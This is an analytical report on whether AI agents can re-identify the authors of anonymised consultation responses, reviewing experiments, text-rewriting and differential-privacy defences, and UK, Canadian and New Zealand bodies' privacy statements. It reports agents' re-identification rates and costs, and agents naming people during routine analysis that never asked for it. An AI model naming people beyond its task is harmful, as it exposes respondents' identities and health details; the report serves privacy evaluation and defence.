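Deleting the identifying passages is more practical. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to mark the kinds of passage that had revealed people's identities. Deleting those passages removed under 3 per cent of the text and roughly halved the attacks' average success rate. But Kimi K3 still identified more than half of the people, and in a consultation the deleted passage may be the respondent's main argument.

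The privacy instruction produced the lowest average, but it can't protect a published file, because an attacker would leave it out. It is more relevant to a deployer's own tools, though the results varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Terra on its highest setting never named the right person, while Gemini 3.7 Flash still did so half the time. In 37 per cent of the cases where agents obeyed and gave no name, they had already retrieved the name during the search. A deployer that relied on the instruction could therefore have respondents' names in its search logs without knowing it.

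### Names that emerge from ordinary analysis

An official might never ask a tool who wrote a submission. Ko and colleagues tested whether agents identify people anyway while doing routine work. They created 60 pairs of small tables. Each table covered ten people, exactly one person appeared in both tables of a pair, and one of the two tables was anonymised. The agent had to answer an ordinary business question that needed both tables, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more.

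Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77 per cent of these tasks, o4-mini in 40 per cent and GPT-5 in 13 per cent. When the agents were asked to find anyone who appeared in both tables, the rates rose to 92, 48 and 85 per cent. An instruction to avoid identifying people cut the rates during routine analysis to 7 per cent or less, and the share of the work the agents completed fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

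Finding one match between two tables of ten rows is much easier than finding one person among thousands of responses. The usual consultation software also gives the model no other data to match the responses against. The risk would grow if a council gave an agent the scrubbed bus responses together with its complaints register and asked whether people who had complained about the 14 bus also opposed the cuts. The council would need only a percentage, but the agent might also tell an official who had no wish to know that respondent 4417 appears to be the woman who complained in May.

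### People who have left few traces

Professors are good targets for a search agent because their employer, research field and publications are all online, and together these usually fit one person. On average across all of Wen and Li's configurations, agents confidently and correctly identified 51 per cent of the professors but only 6 per cent of the actors, even though many actors are well known. A film often has many actors, so a description of an actor's work narrows the search much less.

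Precision also fell. Of the names agents gave with high confidence, 90 per cent were right for professors and 48 per cent for actors. This counts against Lermen and colleagues' argument that error rates should carry over from one group of people to another. An agent that identifies scientists reliably may still give wrong names for bus passengers with high confidence.

The rates drop sharply when researchers don't select people for being easy to find. Wen and Li also ran agents on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, and accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This produced 43 matches (3.4 per cent), with a higher rate among the scientists than in the other two groups. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the true identities, so some of the 43 may be wrong, and the agents may have missed others who could be identified.

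Ko and colleagues also tested agents on two other sets of ordinary text. The first was 40 search histories from the logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006, chosen because the same places, jobs or interests recurred in them. An agent identified ten of the people. The second was 30 ChatGPT conversations with names masked, selected from 1,916 sessions because they touched on private matters. An agent identified one person, and the researchers could confirm the name because they knew everyone in the group of at most 12 people who had written the conversations. For most of the other conversations, the agent could only narrow the author down to a broad group.

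d'Entremont and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, with the search data that Google must share with its rivals. They started with 98,501 named people who had taken part in events such as conferences and sports competitions, built a profile of each from public sources, and looked for that person's searches in the anonymised file. Google's staff checked the suspected matches. The team found 0.094 per cent of its targets, or about 93 people, at an average cost of three hours' work and €105 for each confirmed match. When it started from unusual searches and tried to work out who had made them, which is closer to identifying the author of a submission, it had little success.

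All of these texts differ in length from consultation responses. The answers in Wen and Li's invented interviews come to roughly 800 words, about 20 times the length of an average response to the Department for Transport. Another of Lermen and colleagues' experiments suggests how much length matters. They split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and used software to match users between the sets. At 90 per cent precision, it matched 3 per cent of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. An agent could not identify someone from "more buses on Sundays, please", but it might identify a hospital consultant from two pages describing her department, her research and her commute.

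Consultations attract people of that kind, including academics, doctors, business owners and councillors. Many write on behalf of an organisation and expect readers to know who they are. An academic who answers a consultation on disability benefits as a claimant is a more awkward case. If she mentions her field in passing, a stranger could use her publications to identify her and learn about her medical history.

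### Local records as a substitute

The best evidence about people chosen without regard to their online presence comes from location data. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone location records around each person's real home and workplace. An agent then tried to name each person from these records and public web pages alone. It named 18 people (42 per cent) correctly and one wrongly. Each person took an average of 17 minutes and cost $2.24. A similar attack in 2007, without LLMs, named about 5 per cent of its subjects.

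The 43 volunteers were not celebrities, but 33 appeared by name on an employer's website and 19 in a public residential register. Those in the register were easier to identify. The researchers also searched by hand and judged that 25 of the 43 could be fully identified.

This result applies only to submissions that are equally precise about where their author lives and works, and most are not. But someone who writes "ours is the last house before the bridge, and I teach at the primary school" has given both locations, and a postcode typed into the form could replace the description of the house. The agent would then need to find a page that connects the address or the job to a name.

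Local government publishes many such pages. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a study of an AI tool for searching comments made at public meetings, notes that these comments routinely include the speaker's name and home address. Suppose a resident tells a council meeting that losing the 14 bus would stop her reaching the Tuesday clinic, and later writes the same thing in the online consultation. The minutes then record her name alongside details that remain in her anonymised response. Letters to the local paper, planning objections and posts in a village Facebook group can also link a name to such details. None of the experiments measured how much these local sources would help an agent re-identify people.

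AI agents would help re-identify respondents who take part in public life, such as the organiser of a petition or a parent who speaks at every school meeting. A housebound patient who has never written to anyone but the hospital has left nothing for a stranger's agent to find. The risk to her comes from staff and relatives, who could recognise her without an agent.

Cost no longer protects a large file from re-identification. Running an agent on all 20,000 responses to a bus consultation would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 at Lermen and colleagues' prices, and less than $10,000 at Li's. That is probably too much for a prank but affordable for a newspaper, a company or a political campaign. Running the agent on a single response would cost $4 or less.

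### What a test on consultation responses would need

No published experiment appears to have tested an agent on real consultation responses. Deployers are well placed to commission one, because they often hold respondents' names or email addresses and can check the agent's answers against them. They could follow D'Entremont and colleagues' study, in which the testers saw only the anonymised data and public sources, the organisation that held the original data confirmed or rejected each match, and an ethics board approved the plan.

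Respondents would ideally agree in advance to take part, as the Swiss volunteers did. People who agree may be less worried about privacy than those who refuse, and may have revealed more, so the report on the test should compare the length and personal detail of the two groups' responses. The agent's search queries also disclose clues from the submissions to a search company, so the deployer would need a legal basis and a contract that cover this.

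The sample should be random, come from a national consultation and a local one, and include one-line answers, because selecting only detailed responses would repeat the bias of the existing studies. The deployer should scrub the text with the tool it uses in practice and give the agent everything a recipient would get, including region, ticked boxes and the consultation title.

Several comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. A run without web search would show how much the model learned about the respondents in training. A run with the ticked boxes but no free text would show how much the writing adds to the risk of re-identification. Giving a person an hour and a browser for the same task would provide the human baseline that most of the agent studies lack. Asking a local resident to read the same responses would show whether neighbours pose a greater risk than strangers using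 agents.

The testers would have to block any page that publishes the responses. When Wen and Li first ran an agent on Anthropic's 1,250 interviews, 60 of its 124 confident answers pointed to the published dataset instead of a person. Agents also search differently each time, so the testers would need to run the agent several times on each response. They should count wrong names as carefully as right ones.

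The sample must be large, because one identifiable person is enough to make the whole file personal data. If an agent named none of 300 randomly chosen respondents, it could plausibly still name almost 1 per cent of all respondents, or nearly 200 people in a consultation with 20,000 responses.

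## Rewriting submissions to hide their authors

Masking names leaves in place the ordinary phrases that gave people away in Wen and Li's tests. Other methods change those phrases. An editor can make details vaguer, an LLM can rewrite a text until another LLM can no longer guess its author's traits, a program can make random changes, or a deployer can pass on only the submissions' themes. Each method removes information that an official might need, so a fair test has to measure usefulness as well as privacy.

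### Three strengths of rewriting

Generalisation replaces a detail with a broader one that more people share. When Adeseye and colleagues anonymised their workplace interviews, a man who managed 15 people at a branch in Jaffna was described as the manager of a medium-sized team in northern Sri Lanka. If a broader word was not enough, their software rewrote the whole sentence. One speaker had said that only he and the senior developer could test a prototype, and the software's version used the phrase "a limited number of staff" instead.

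A light rewrite of the Port Carrow submission might read:

> I am a health worker in a coastal village. I have used a wheelchair since an accident some years ago, and without the 14 bus I cannot reach the weekly clinic.

A stranger can no longer search for the ferry accident, but the bus number still narrows the search to the villages on one route. Margaret Ellery's colleagues would recognise her immediately. The transport planner still knows the route and the need for wheelchair access, but not that the clinic is on Tuesdays, and so might keep the Thursday bus instead.

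A stronger rewrite removes the route as well:

> I live in a rural area and have limited mobility. Without the local bus I could not get to a health clinic.

Thousands of people in a national consultation could have written this. The planner can't tell which bus it concerns or whether that bus needs a wheelchair space. The rewrite has also changed the meaning, because the writer now sounds like a patient missing an appointment, which is a smaller problem than a village losing its midwife's clinic.

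At full strength, the planner receives only totals, which are invented here:

> Access to health care: 212 responses. Access for disabled passengers: 148 responses.

Nobody could identify Margaret Ellery from these figures. The planner learns how common each concern is, but not that one person raised both, or where she lives.

An editor who knows how a submission will be used can do better than any of these. A bus planner doesn't need the writer's occupation, so "I use a wheelchair, and without the 14 bus on Tuesdays I cannot get to work" keeps most of what matters for the timetable. That version would be less useful to a health official, though, and the writer's neighbours might still recognise her.

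### One model guesses and another rewrites

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that most recent work on LLM rewriting builds on. One LLM reads the text, guesses eight traits of the author, such as age, job and location, and explains which words led to each guess. A second LLM rewrites those words. The process repeats on the new version until the first LLM has no guesses left or a set number of rounds is reached.

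The explanations help because several phrases can reveal the same fact. In one example, the author mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. If a tool hides only one of these statements, the other still reveals the author's age.

The researchers tested the method on 426 Reddit profiles of up to about 700 words, with GPT-4 as the attacker. GPT-4 guessed 86.7 per cent of the traits correctly from the original text, 66.3 per cent after Microsoft's Azure tool had masked it, 45.3 per cent after three rounds of rewriting and 41.6 per cent after five. When an LLM rewrote the text five times without seeing any guesses, GPT-4's accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than after five rounds with them.

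Precise places were the easiest to hide. After three rounds the attacker named the right city in 1.3 per cent of cases, against 24.6 per cent after Azure's masking. It still got the country right 46.1 per cent of the time, which is harmless in a national bus consultation. Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. The attacker correctly guessed that one author was a woman from a comment about shades of lipstick, although the rewrite had removed every direct reference to her sex.

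Fifty people also rated how well a sample of the rewritten texts kept their original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The LLM rewrites scored 0.73 and Azure's masked versions 0.47. The rewrites' score fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three, so each further gain in privacy came with some loss of meaning. Rewriting was cheap, at under 3.5 cents per comment per round, or at most $3,500 for five rounds on 20,000 comments.

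The main weakness is the fixed list of eight traits, which leaves out Margaret Ellery's wheelchair and the ferry accident.

### Rewriting against agents that search the web

Li and colleagues at Northeastern University addressed this weakness in May 2026 with a system called AURA. An LLM with web search first reads the text once and lists anything else that might identify this particular person. Models then guess and rewrite in rounds, as before, but AURA uses the result only to find which passages need to change. It cuts those passages from the original, leaves the rest in the speaker's own words, and has a model write several possible replacements.

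Other models score each rewritten version on how much an attacker could still infer from it and how much a researcher would lose. AURA picks the version that reveals the least and, if versions tie, the most useful of them.

The team tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews, all of which an agent had already linked to a person or a small group. To measure how useful the interviews remained after rewriting, they paired facts about each speaker with points the speaker had made. For Margaret Ellery, one pair would be "midwife" and "needs the 14 bus". They then had an LLM check how many of the 4,758 pairs it could still recover from the rewritten interviews.

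The table shows how many of the 53 people each attacking agent identified.

| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio masking | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One LLM rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One LLM rewrite, minimal prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| The 2024 method | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight traits only (GPT-4.1) | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
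| AURA with added traits (GPT-4.1) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA with added traits (Qwen3.5-35B) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

Most of the gain in privacy comes from adding traits specific to each person, while the gain in usefulness over the 2024 method comes from rewriting only the risky passages.

Rewriting the text once with a detailed prompt protected people little better than masking did. The prompt listed what to preserve as well as what to change, and the model seems to have preserved too much. An official who asks a chatbot to "anonymise this but keep everything useful" may well get a similar result.

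The rewrites lost much more information about the people writing than about what they said. AURA with eight traits kept 95.1 per cent of the points people made but only 75.3 per cent of the facts about the people themselves. A planner who only wants to know what people think of the 14 bus would lose little, but one who wants to know whether disabled people think differently would lose more.

These interviews were hard cases, so ordinary responses should be safer, but the attackers were weaker than the best ones in Wen and Li's later tests. Results also varied greatly with the attacker. Gemini-3-Flash identified nobody after AURA's GPT-4.1 rewrites with added traits, while GPT-5.4-mini identified six people from the same texts, so testing rewrites with only one agent could easily mislead a deployer. Even with the best results, the file would not be anonymous under the EDPB's draft.

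### Whether the themes survive

Adeseye and colleagues analysed their interviews before and after anonymisation and compared the results. The themes assigned to the text agreed more than 92 per cent of the time, and word counts and topic clusters changed by less than 3 per cent. Emotional tone changed more easily, particularly where the software had deleted passages or substituted standard labels. Rewriting in context preserved tone better, with an average match of 94.8 per cent.

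This is encouraging for theme analysis, but it is unclear how much of the 8 per cent disagreement anonymisation caused, because two analyses of the same unaltered text would also differ somewhat. The transcripts were also 4,000 to 13,000 words long. When a speaker repeats a point several times in an hour, removing one mention can leave the theme intact, but each point appears only once in a 34-word response.

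A deployer could do the missing test with few resources. It would run its theme tool twice on 500 original responses, to see how much the results vary when the text stays the same, and then once on the rewritten versions. It should count rare themes separately, since rewriting is most likely to remove those.

### Adding random noise

Unlike any of these methods, differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Software achieves this by adding random changes, or noise. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

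When software applies it to each text separately, the definition compares any two possible originals, x and y. For every possible output z:

Pr[x becomes z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[y becomes z]

Suppose x is Margaret Ellery's submission and y is "more buses on Sundays, please". If ε is 0, both texts are equally likely to produce any given output, so the output reveals nothing about which one went in. If ε is 1, one text can be at most 2.7 times as likely as the other to have produced it. At 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which is hardly a limit. (The full definition often allows a small probability of failure as well.)

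Many text methods replace each word with one drawn at random from a list of plausible alternatives. A low ε makes unlikely words almost as probable as likely ones. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods on a short review whose author said a product had helped and asked the company not to share their name. At ε = 10, one method produced "I am being used by Asos" and another produced nothing. At ε = 1,000, one method returned the review almost word for word, while others still produced nonsense. The same ε can therefore give very different protection, partly because some methods apply it to each word and others to the whole text.

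The Northeastern team tested a word-by-word method, DP-MLM, on the same 53 interviews. At ε = 10 per word, no agent identified anyone, but the text kept none of the 4,758 pairs. At ε = 140, the text kept 59.3 per cent of the pairs, and the agents identified between 4 and 10 people. With the 2024 method, the text kept more of the pairs, and the agents made between 10 and 12 identifications.

The formal privacy guarantee was weak even where the text had become useless. The limits for each word add up, so ε = 10 per word can mean ε = 340 for a 34-word submission, which guarantees almost no privacy. In practice the noise protected the interviewees far better than that, but only the weak guarantee has been proved.

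*DP-IPI* (2026) reports a compromise for medical notes: adding noise only to the indirect identifiers that software detects. The notes stayed about as useful as ones with only the usual identifiers removed. However, the method can't protect details the software misses, so it depends on recall just as masking does.

### Passing on themes alone

Noise does much less damage to totals than to sentences. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) uses this to summarise complaints and reviews. The analyst first fixes a list of themes without looking at the responses to be protected. Software inside the organisation then gives each response a total weight of at most one, divided among the themes it mentions. It adds up the weights for each theme, adds noise and keeps the themes with the largest totals. An LLM writes the summary from these noisy totals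 alone, and a checking program rejects any claim that the totals do not support.

With ε = 1, 95 per cent of the time the noise in the simplest version changes a total by less than three. A theme with a weight of 212 would therefore usually appear as between 209 and 215, which makes no difference to a bus planner. On a ward with eight nurses, the same noise would stop a manager from being sure that all eight had complained.

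The method works poorly for unusual responses. One person can add at most one to any total, so the noise hides a concern that only Margaret Ellery raises, as it is meant to. The Department for Transport looks for rare themes, which a deployer using this method can't do. A list fixed beforehand also leaves out any problem that nobody expected.

The guarantee may not cover all of a person's submissions if they respond more than once. Razeghi's method can cap each person's total contribution, but the US consumer complaints used in the tests had no reliable code linking complaints from the same person, so the guarantee applied only to each complaint separately. *Urania* (2025), which summarises chatbot conversations with differential privacy, also protects each conversation separately.

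Ordinary summaries have no such protection, and quotations are the main danger. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable text in 3,000 artificial conversations, grouped the conversations by topic and published a summary of each group. When the summaries quoted examples, they leaked planted text from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleting text that matched known patterns stopped every leak, but also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32.

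The test was easy because the deletion step had been set up to recognise the planted text. Mehta warns that this kind of pattern matching misses people whom the text describes but doesn't name. The Canadian guidance calls for exact quotations, and one containing "the only midwife in Port Carrow" would pass a pattern check.

### The anonymiser reads the raw text

An LLM must read personal details before it can hide them, which Duan and colleagues call a privacy paradox. Someone who reads the rewritten text might work out who wrote it, but a company that receives the original certainly has the personal data. Using one cloud LLM to rewrite raw submissions before another analyses them only changes which company sees the raw text.

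The anonymiser could run on the deployer's own computers, but in December 2025 Duan and colleagues found that the 2024 method worked badly when simply moved to a small local model. The small model acted on imagined clues and removed harmless text until a lively story had become a bland summary. The researchers added a third step, in which the model judges whether the text supports each guess about the author. The program ignores unsupported guesses and stops when no supported ones remain.

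The test used 525 artificial Reddit conversations and Llama 3 8B, a model that fits on an ordinary graphics card. An LLM scored the usefulness of the rewritten text from 0 to 1, judging whether it was readable, kept the original meaning and avoided invented content.

| Method | Traits guessed correctly | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 44% | 1.00 |
| 2024 method, small local model | 19% | 0.73 |
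| With the extra checking step, same model | 21% | 0.88 |
| 2024 method, large DeepSeek model | 21% | 0.83 |

The small model with the check therefore did about as well as a model many times its size. Five people compared the outputs and preferred the checked version 88 per cent of the time and the unchecked one 4 per cent. On 885 real posts in which people disclosed health conditions, the attacker's success rate fell from 49 to 11 per cent.

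So the objection holds only when the anonymiser runs somewhere the raw text should not go. Either way, the deployer needs a legal basis for the rewriting. If it has a valid contract with a cloud supplier to process personal data, anonymising the text on that supplier's system does not protect respondents from the supplier, but it can protect them from later readers, such as members of the public who see a quotation.

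The open models Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B did as well as GPT-4.1 in AURA's tests, so a deployer could run the rewriting itself. But AURA's search for extra traits needs particular caution, because it would still send clues to a search company. A deployer with a capable local model may not need an outside LLM at all, since the same model could probably sort the original responses into themes.

### What rewriting does to a citizen's words

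Officials have to consider what people actually said, and English courts expect them to take consultation responses conscientiously into account. A rewritten response may contain something the citizen never wrote. In Duan and colleagues' tests, the small model with the checking step added unsupported information in about 5 per cent of its rewrites, and in about 9 per cent of those for posts about health. At 5 per cent, about 1,000 rewrites in a consultation with 20,000 responses would contain invented information. People who checked a sample of AURA's rewrites judged 87 per cent faithful to the original.

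Rewriting also changes how strongly people seem to feel, and the effect depends on the method. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that LLM edits changed the meaning of essays more than human edits did, and roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative language. Arnold (2026), in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, ran 9,691 web documents through two noise-based rewriters and found that personal, persuasive writing became more like neutral reports, with fewer personal pronouns, direct questions and words for place and time. This could make an angry complaint and a mild suggestion sound alike.

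Rewriting changes some people's writing more than others'. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), LLM rewrites of personal stories had fewer first-person pronouns and small grammatical words than the originals. The changes were largest in transcripts of speech, and larger in informal Reddit posts than in stories already written in a formal style. Telling the LLMs to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by only about a third. Respondents who write as they talk would probably lose the most of their voice, and they may already find it hardest to be heard by officials.

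The same flattening is useful for privacy. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that LLM rewriting of academic abstracts weakened the traces of the author's native language. This effect might help hide the identity of a refugee who complains about a housing officer.

One reply to the objection is that the supplier and the public could receive the rewritten version while a few officials keep the original and check it before making a decision. This protects fairness, but the deployer's file is still personal data.

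Another option is to let respondents approve the changes. Staab and colleagues suggest warning people before they post a comment that it reveals something about them, and offering a less revealing version. A consultation form could do the same with a small model running on the respondent's own device. Margaret Ellery might agree to remove the ferry accident, but if she kept "the only midwife", her response would still be personal data.

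## What public bodies say about personal data, and whether it holds

Most of the public bodies described here remove names from responses, run the model in a closed system, and describe the arrangement in a privacy notice, a transparency record or a report. None of the bodies tells respondents that it rewrites their answers before a model processes them. Some warn that AI may analyse personal data and others promise that it never will, although their arrangements look much alike.

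### The published statements

Two tools for analysing consultations are furthest along in UK central government. Consult, built by the Incubator for AI at DSIT, has supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. The government plans to offer it to every central department from 2027. The Department for Transport has its own Consultation Analysis Tool, which runs Google's Gemini models on Google's cloud. In April, Horton (2026) reported in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the department had rolled it out.

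Respondents learn about such tools from privacy notices. The main ones are a notice that DSIT updated in October 2025, the Department for Transport's *DfT online forms, surveys and consultations privacy notice*, and the Intellectual Property Office's *Privacy notice for personal data processed for consultations*. The last covers responses that the office may send to DSIT for analysis. Transport for London's *AI Public Disclosure Statement* describes its trials from March 2026. The *AI public disclosure statement* for Talk London, the Greater London Authority's consultation website, is almost identical.

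Two Canadian federal bodies have described finished projects that used LLMs. Officials compiled the Treasury Board of Canada's report *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service* partly with Microsoft Copilot. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department, used four commercial LLMs to sort more than 64,600 answers from over 11,300 people, according to its *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026).

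The New Zealand Ministry of Transport (2024) released details of a Copilot trial after a formal request from a civil liberties group. The national transport agency (NZTA), a separate body, gives a much shorter account in *How we protect your information*.

| Body | Tool | What it removes first | Who can read the text | What it claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, record on Consult | GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud | Nothing from the free text | Cleared staff and officials, not Microsoft or OpenAI | No personal data in the historic test data |
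| DSIT, own consultations | Unnamed AI | Not stated | DSIT and any bodies it announces | AI analysis may include personal data that people disclose |
| Intellectual Property Office | Unnamed AI | Personal data, by "reasonable and proportionate steps" | Authorised people only | The tool does not copy or share data |
| Department for Transport | Gemini on Google's cloud | Names and contact details | Officials, other departments, research firms | AI may analyse personal data |
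| TfL | Unnamed AI, on trial | Names, contact details, anything else identifying | TfL, and supplier's staff with permission | AI sees only anonymised text |
| Talk London | Unnamed AI, on trial | As TfL | As TfL | As TfL, with trial data deleted within 30 days |
| Treasury Board of Canada | Microsoft Copilot | Identifiers such as names of people and companies | Not stated | Identifiers removed |
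| ISED | Four commercial LLMs | Not stated | Anyone, since ISED published the data | Nothing about privacy |
| New Zealand Ministry of Transport | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Names and contact details | Named staff | All personal information removed |
| NZTA | Unnamed AI | Not stated | Staff, and the public if published | AI use follows its privacy standards |

These are the bodies' own descriptions, and their practice may be stricter.

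European institutions have said less about AI. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, that it planned an in-house tool to analyse free-text feedback on its "Have your say" website, where people can write in any of 24 languages. Name-removal tools work much better in some languages than in others, so a single promise about what the Commission removes could be reliable for English speakers but not for others.

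The statements raise four questions that have to be answered separately: whether names have been removed, whether the supplier can see the text or train on it, whether the text is pseudonymised, and whether it is anonymous.

### Consult's historic data

In May 2025, DSIT wrote in the record on Consult that "There is no personal data included in historic consultation data." The sentence refers to old responses that departments had lent the team for testing, which also used invented responses. It does not cover the live consultations that departments have since run through the tool.

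Even for the old data, the basis for the sentence is unclear, because DSIT does not explain who checked the responses or how. The Incubator's team changed none of the free text, so any removal must have happened beforehand in the departments, which may still have held the originals. Two of the people who labelled responses for the test were policy advisers who had worked on the original consultation, so they were better able than most to recognise a respondent.

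The claim could be close to true for some subjects. DSIT's example is a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, with themes such as "freedom of choice", which most people can argue about without mentioning themselves. Other subjects are more personal. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports an evaluation on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, where a respondent might well describe an injury and the clinic that caused it.

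DSIT also lists the tool's risks in the record, but does not list re-identification among them. The risks it lists are bias, the opacity of commercial models, specialist vocabulary, and legal questions about whether somebody still reads every response.

The notices for live consultations are more cautious. The Intellectual Property Office describes a process that matches Consult's, in which a tool finds themes, a policy team approves them and the tool then maps each response to them. It promises to take reasonable steps to remove personal data, but not that all of it will be removed. DSIT, the department that built Consult, has the most accurate notice of all. It lists "any personal data you volunteer by way of evidence or example" among the data it collects and tells people that AI analysis may include it.

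### Names and contact details removed

A promise to remove names can mean deleting the column of names that respondents typed into a separate box, or removing names from the comments themselves, such as the sign-off "Margaret Ellery, Port Carrow". Deleting the column removes every name in it, but software or a person searching the comments will sometimes miss one. Most of the statements don't make clear which of these the body does.

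The Department for Transport lists only two items of personal data that it collects from everyone, name and email address, and both come from boxes on the form. It also warns that AI may analyse personal data after the department has removed names and contact details. The department must therefore accept that some personal data stays in the comments, but it never explains this to the people writing them.

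TfL promises much more, saying that a "built-in data-cleaning process" removes "any information that could identify you". Read literally, that includes Margaret Ellery's job, her wheelchair and the ferry accident. The tools that researchers have tested cannot do this reliably, and most do not look for occupations. TfL does not name its tool or give an error rate. The Department for Transport has published a long evaluation of how well its tool finds themes, but the section on data protection is two sentences long and does not give the share of names that remain in the text.

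The Treasury Board of Canada removed company names as well as personal names. This is sensible, because the name of a one-woman firm identifies its owner as surely as her own name does, and replies about AI policy often include the respondent's role and organisation.

The New Zealand Ministry of Transport made a broader claim about its Copilot pilot than its privacy assessment supported. The assessment, from June 2024, defined the personal information involved as anything identifying that submitters provided, "including names and contact details", but listed only names and contact information as data Copilot would not receive. In August the ministry told the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties that staff had removed "all personal information" before using the tool, and gave this as its reason for not letting people opt out.

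The pilot covered a consultation on speed limits. If a parent had described the crash that injured her son, her submission would have counted as containing no personal information once her name was removed, and she could not have refused to let an AI tool read it.

Removing names is still worth doing, because it stops a casual reader from learning who wrote a comment and takes away the easiest search term. But in Wen and Li's tests, agents could still identify many people after software had masked the names, so removing names does very little to show that a public body's text is anonymous.

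### Suppliers that cannot see the text or train on it

Most large deployers run a commercial model in a tenancy, a part of the supplier's cloud reserved for one customer. This arrangement uses access controls to keep the supplier's employees from reading responses, and a ban on training to keep the text out of later models, which might otherwise reproduce parts of it for strangers. Both protections are valuable, but respondents cannot verify them.

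DSIT says without qualification that Microsoft and OpenAI cannot see the consultation data. TfL says the supplier's staff cannot access raw data unless TfL permits it for a specific purpose. TfL's wording is more informative because it makes clear that access is possible, for example when something breaks. It also seems to imply that the raw responses, not only the cleaned ones, are stored where the supplier's staff could reach them.

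In New Zealand, the ministry said in the consultation document that it would avoid putting personal information into any AI tool "outside our network". Copilot ran inside the ministry's own tenancy, so the ministry would have kept this promise even if it had removed no personal information from the submissions. Few members of the public would have understood that the promise allowed this.

Banning a supplier from training on responses does not stop the public body from reusing them. The Department for Transport reserves the right to use responses to trial and develop AI, provided personal data stays in systems it controls. DSIT may use responses to improve its processing as it develops its products. Someone who answers a question about buses probably doesn't expect their response to be used to test software. If the responses are personal data, the body must show that this further use is compatible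 with the original purpose or justify it separately.

Restricting access also doesn't make the text any less identifying, because the people who can open the file can still recognise the village midwife. Under the EDPB's draft rule on processors, the supplier holds personal data whenever the deployer it works for does, even if no employee ever reads the text.

### Pseudonymised text and the original file

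None of these bodies calls its responses pseudonymised, although that is often the most accurate term for the text the model receives. The Department for Transport keeps personal data for up to 12 months after a consultation closes and then anonymises it. Officials need the analysis well before then, so the department can still identify respondents when the AI processes their answers. DSIT keeps personal data for one to seven years.

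Sending the text without a respondent number does not break its link to the author while the deployer keeps the original file, because an official can find the author by searching for the wording. If the scrubbed copy contains "without the 14 bus I cannot reach the Tuesday clinic", a search of the originals for those words will find Margaret Ellery's name and email address beside them, even if a few words elsewhere have been masked. The search fails only for copied campaign text, which would return hundreds of names, and for very short answers that many people gave in the same words.

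Under the ICO's test, the text therefore stays personal data for the deployer as long as the originals exist. Deleting them early has a drawback, since an official may later need them to prove that the department considered a particular response. The Single Resolution Board kept its key for this reason.

### Text described as anonymous

TfL and Talk London tell people that the AI will be given only anonymised text. But their statements open with a warning that AI may analyse "any personal data you provide", and the two claims cannot both be literally true. The opening closely follows the Department for Transport's older notice, so the London bodies may have adopted its warning and then added the stronger promise of anonymisation.

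The promise holds only if TfL cannot match the cleaned text to its own records and nobody else reasonably likely to try could identify any of the writers. TfL's reference to raw data suggests that it keeps the originals, at least for a time. In any large consultation, a few responses, like Margaret Ellery's, are also likely to describe an unusual life and fail the ICO's test, the one that applies to TfL.

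Most individual comments would pass the test. If someone writes only that the lift at a station keeps breaking down, a stranger has almost nothing to identify them by among London's millions of residents. TfL could reasonably claim that such comments are anonymous to anyone outside TfL, but it has made that claim for every response, including those it has not read.

Some bodies make a similar promise about what they publish. In a closed call for evidence, the UK government told respondents that it would anonymise any responses it published and take "all reasonable measures" to prevent people and organisations from being identified. Those measures may well be reasonable, but respondents will take "will be anonymised" as a guarantee. In its draft, the EDPB tells controllers to avoid the word if anyone is still identifiable.

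### The deployers' best case

A public body accused of overclaiming can reasonably reply that very few people ever see the text. All of the Incubator for AI's staff have security clearance, the applications and databases run in a London data centre, and the system accepts connections only from listed government addresses. The re-identification experiments assumed that the attacker already had the text, but here an attacker, even one using an AI agent, would first have to break in or be an insider.

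The old method also exposed the text to people. Teams of officials read every response, or the department paid outside consultants up to £100,000 per consultation to do it. If a model sorts 100,000 responses and officials read a sample of a few hundred, far fewer people see the text. The Department for Transport needs readers mainly to check the themes and choose quotations. Departments lose much of this advantage if they ask people to check every answer, as in the disability benefits evaluation, which used 125 reviewers.

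Officials have even less motive to identify respondents. An official with a deadline has no reason to work out who made a particular complaint, and would face discipline for misusing the file. Most responses are short and contain little worth finding.

All of this makes harm unlikely, and a department should include it in its impact assessment. But it does not make the text anonymous, because the department holds the names and can identify the writers without any attack, whatever its motives.

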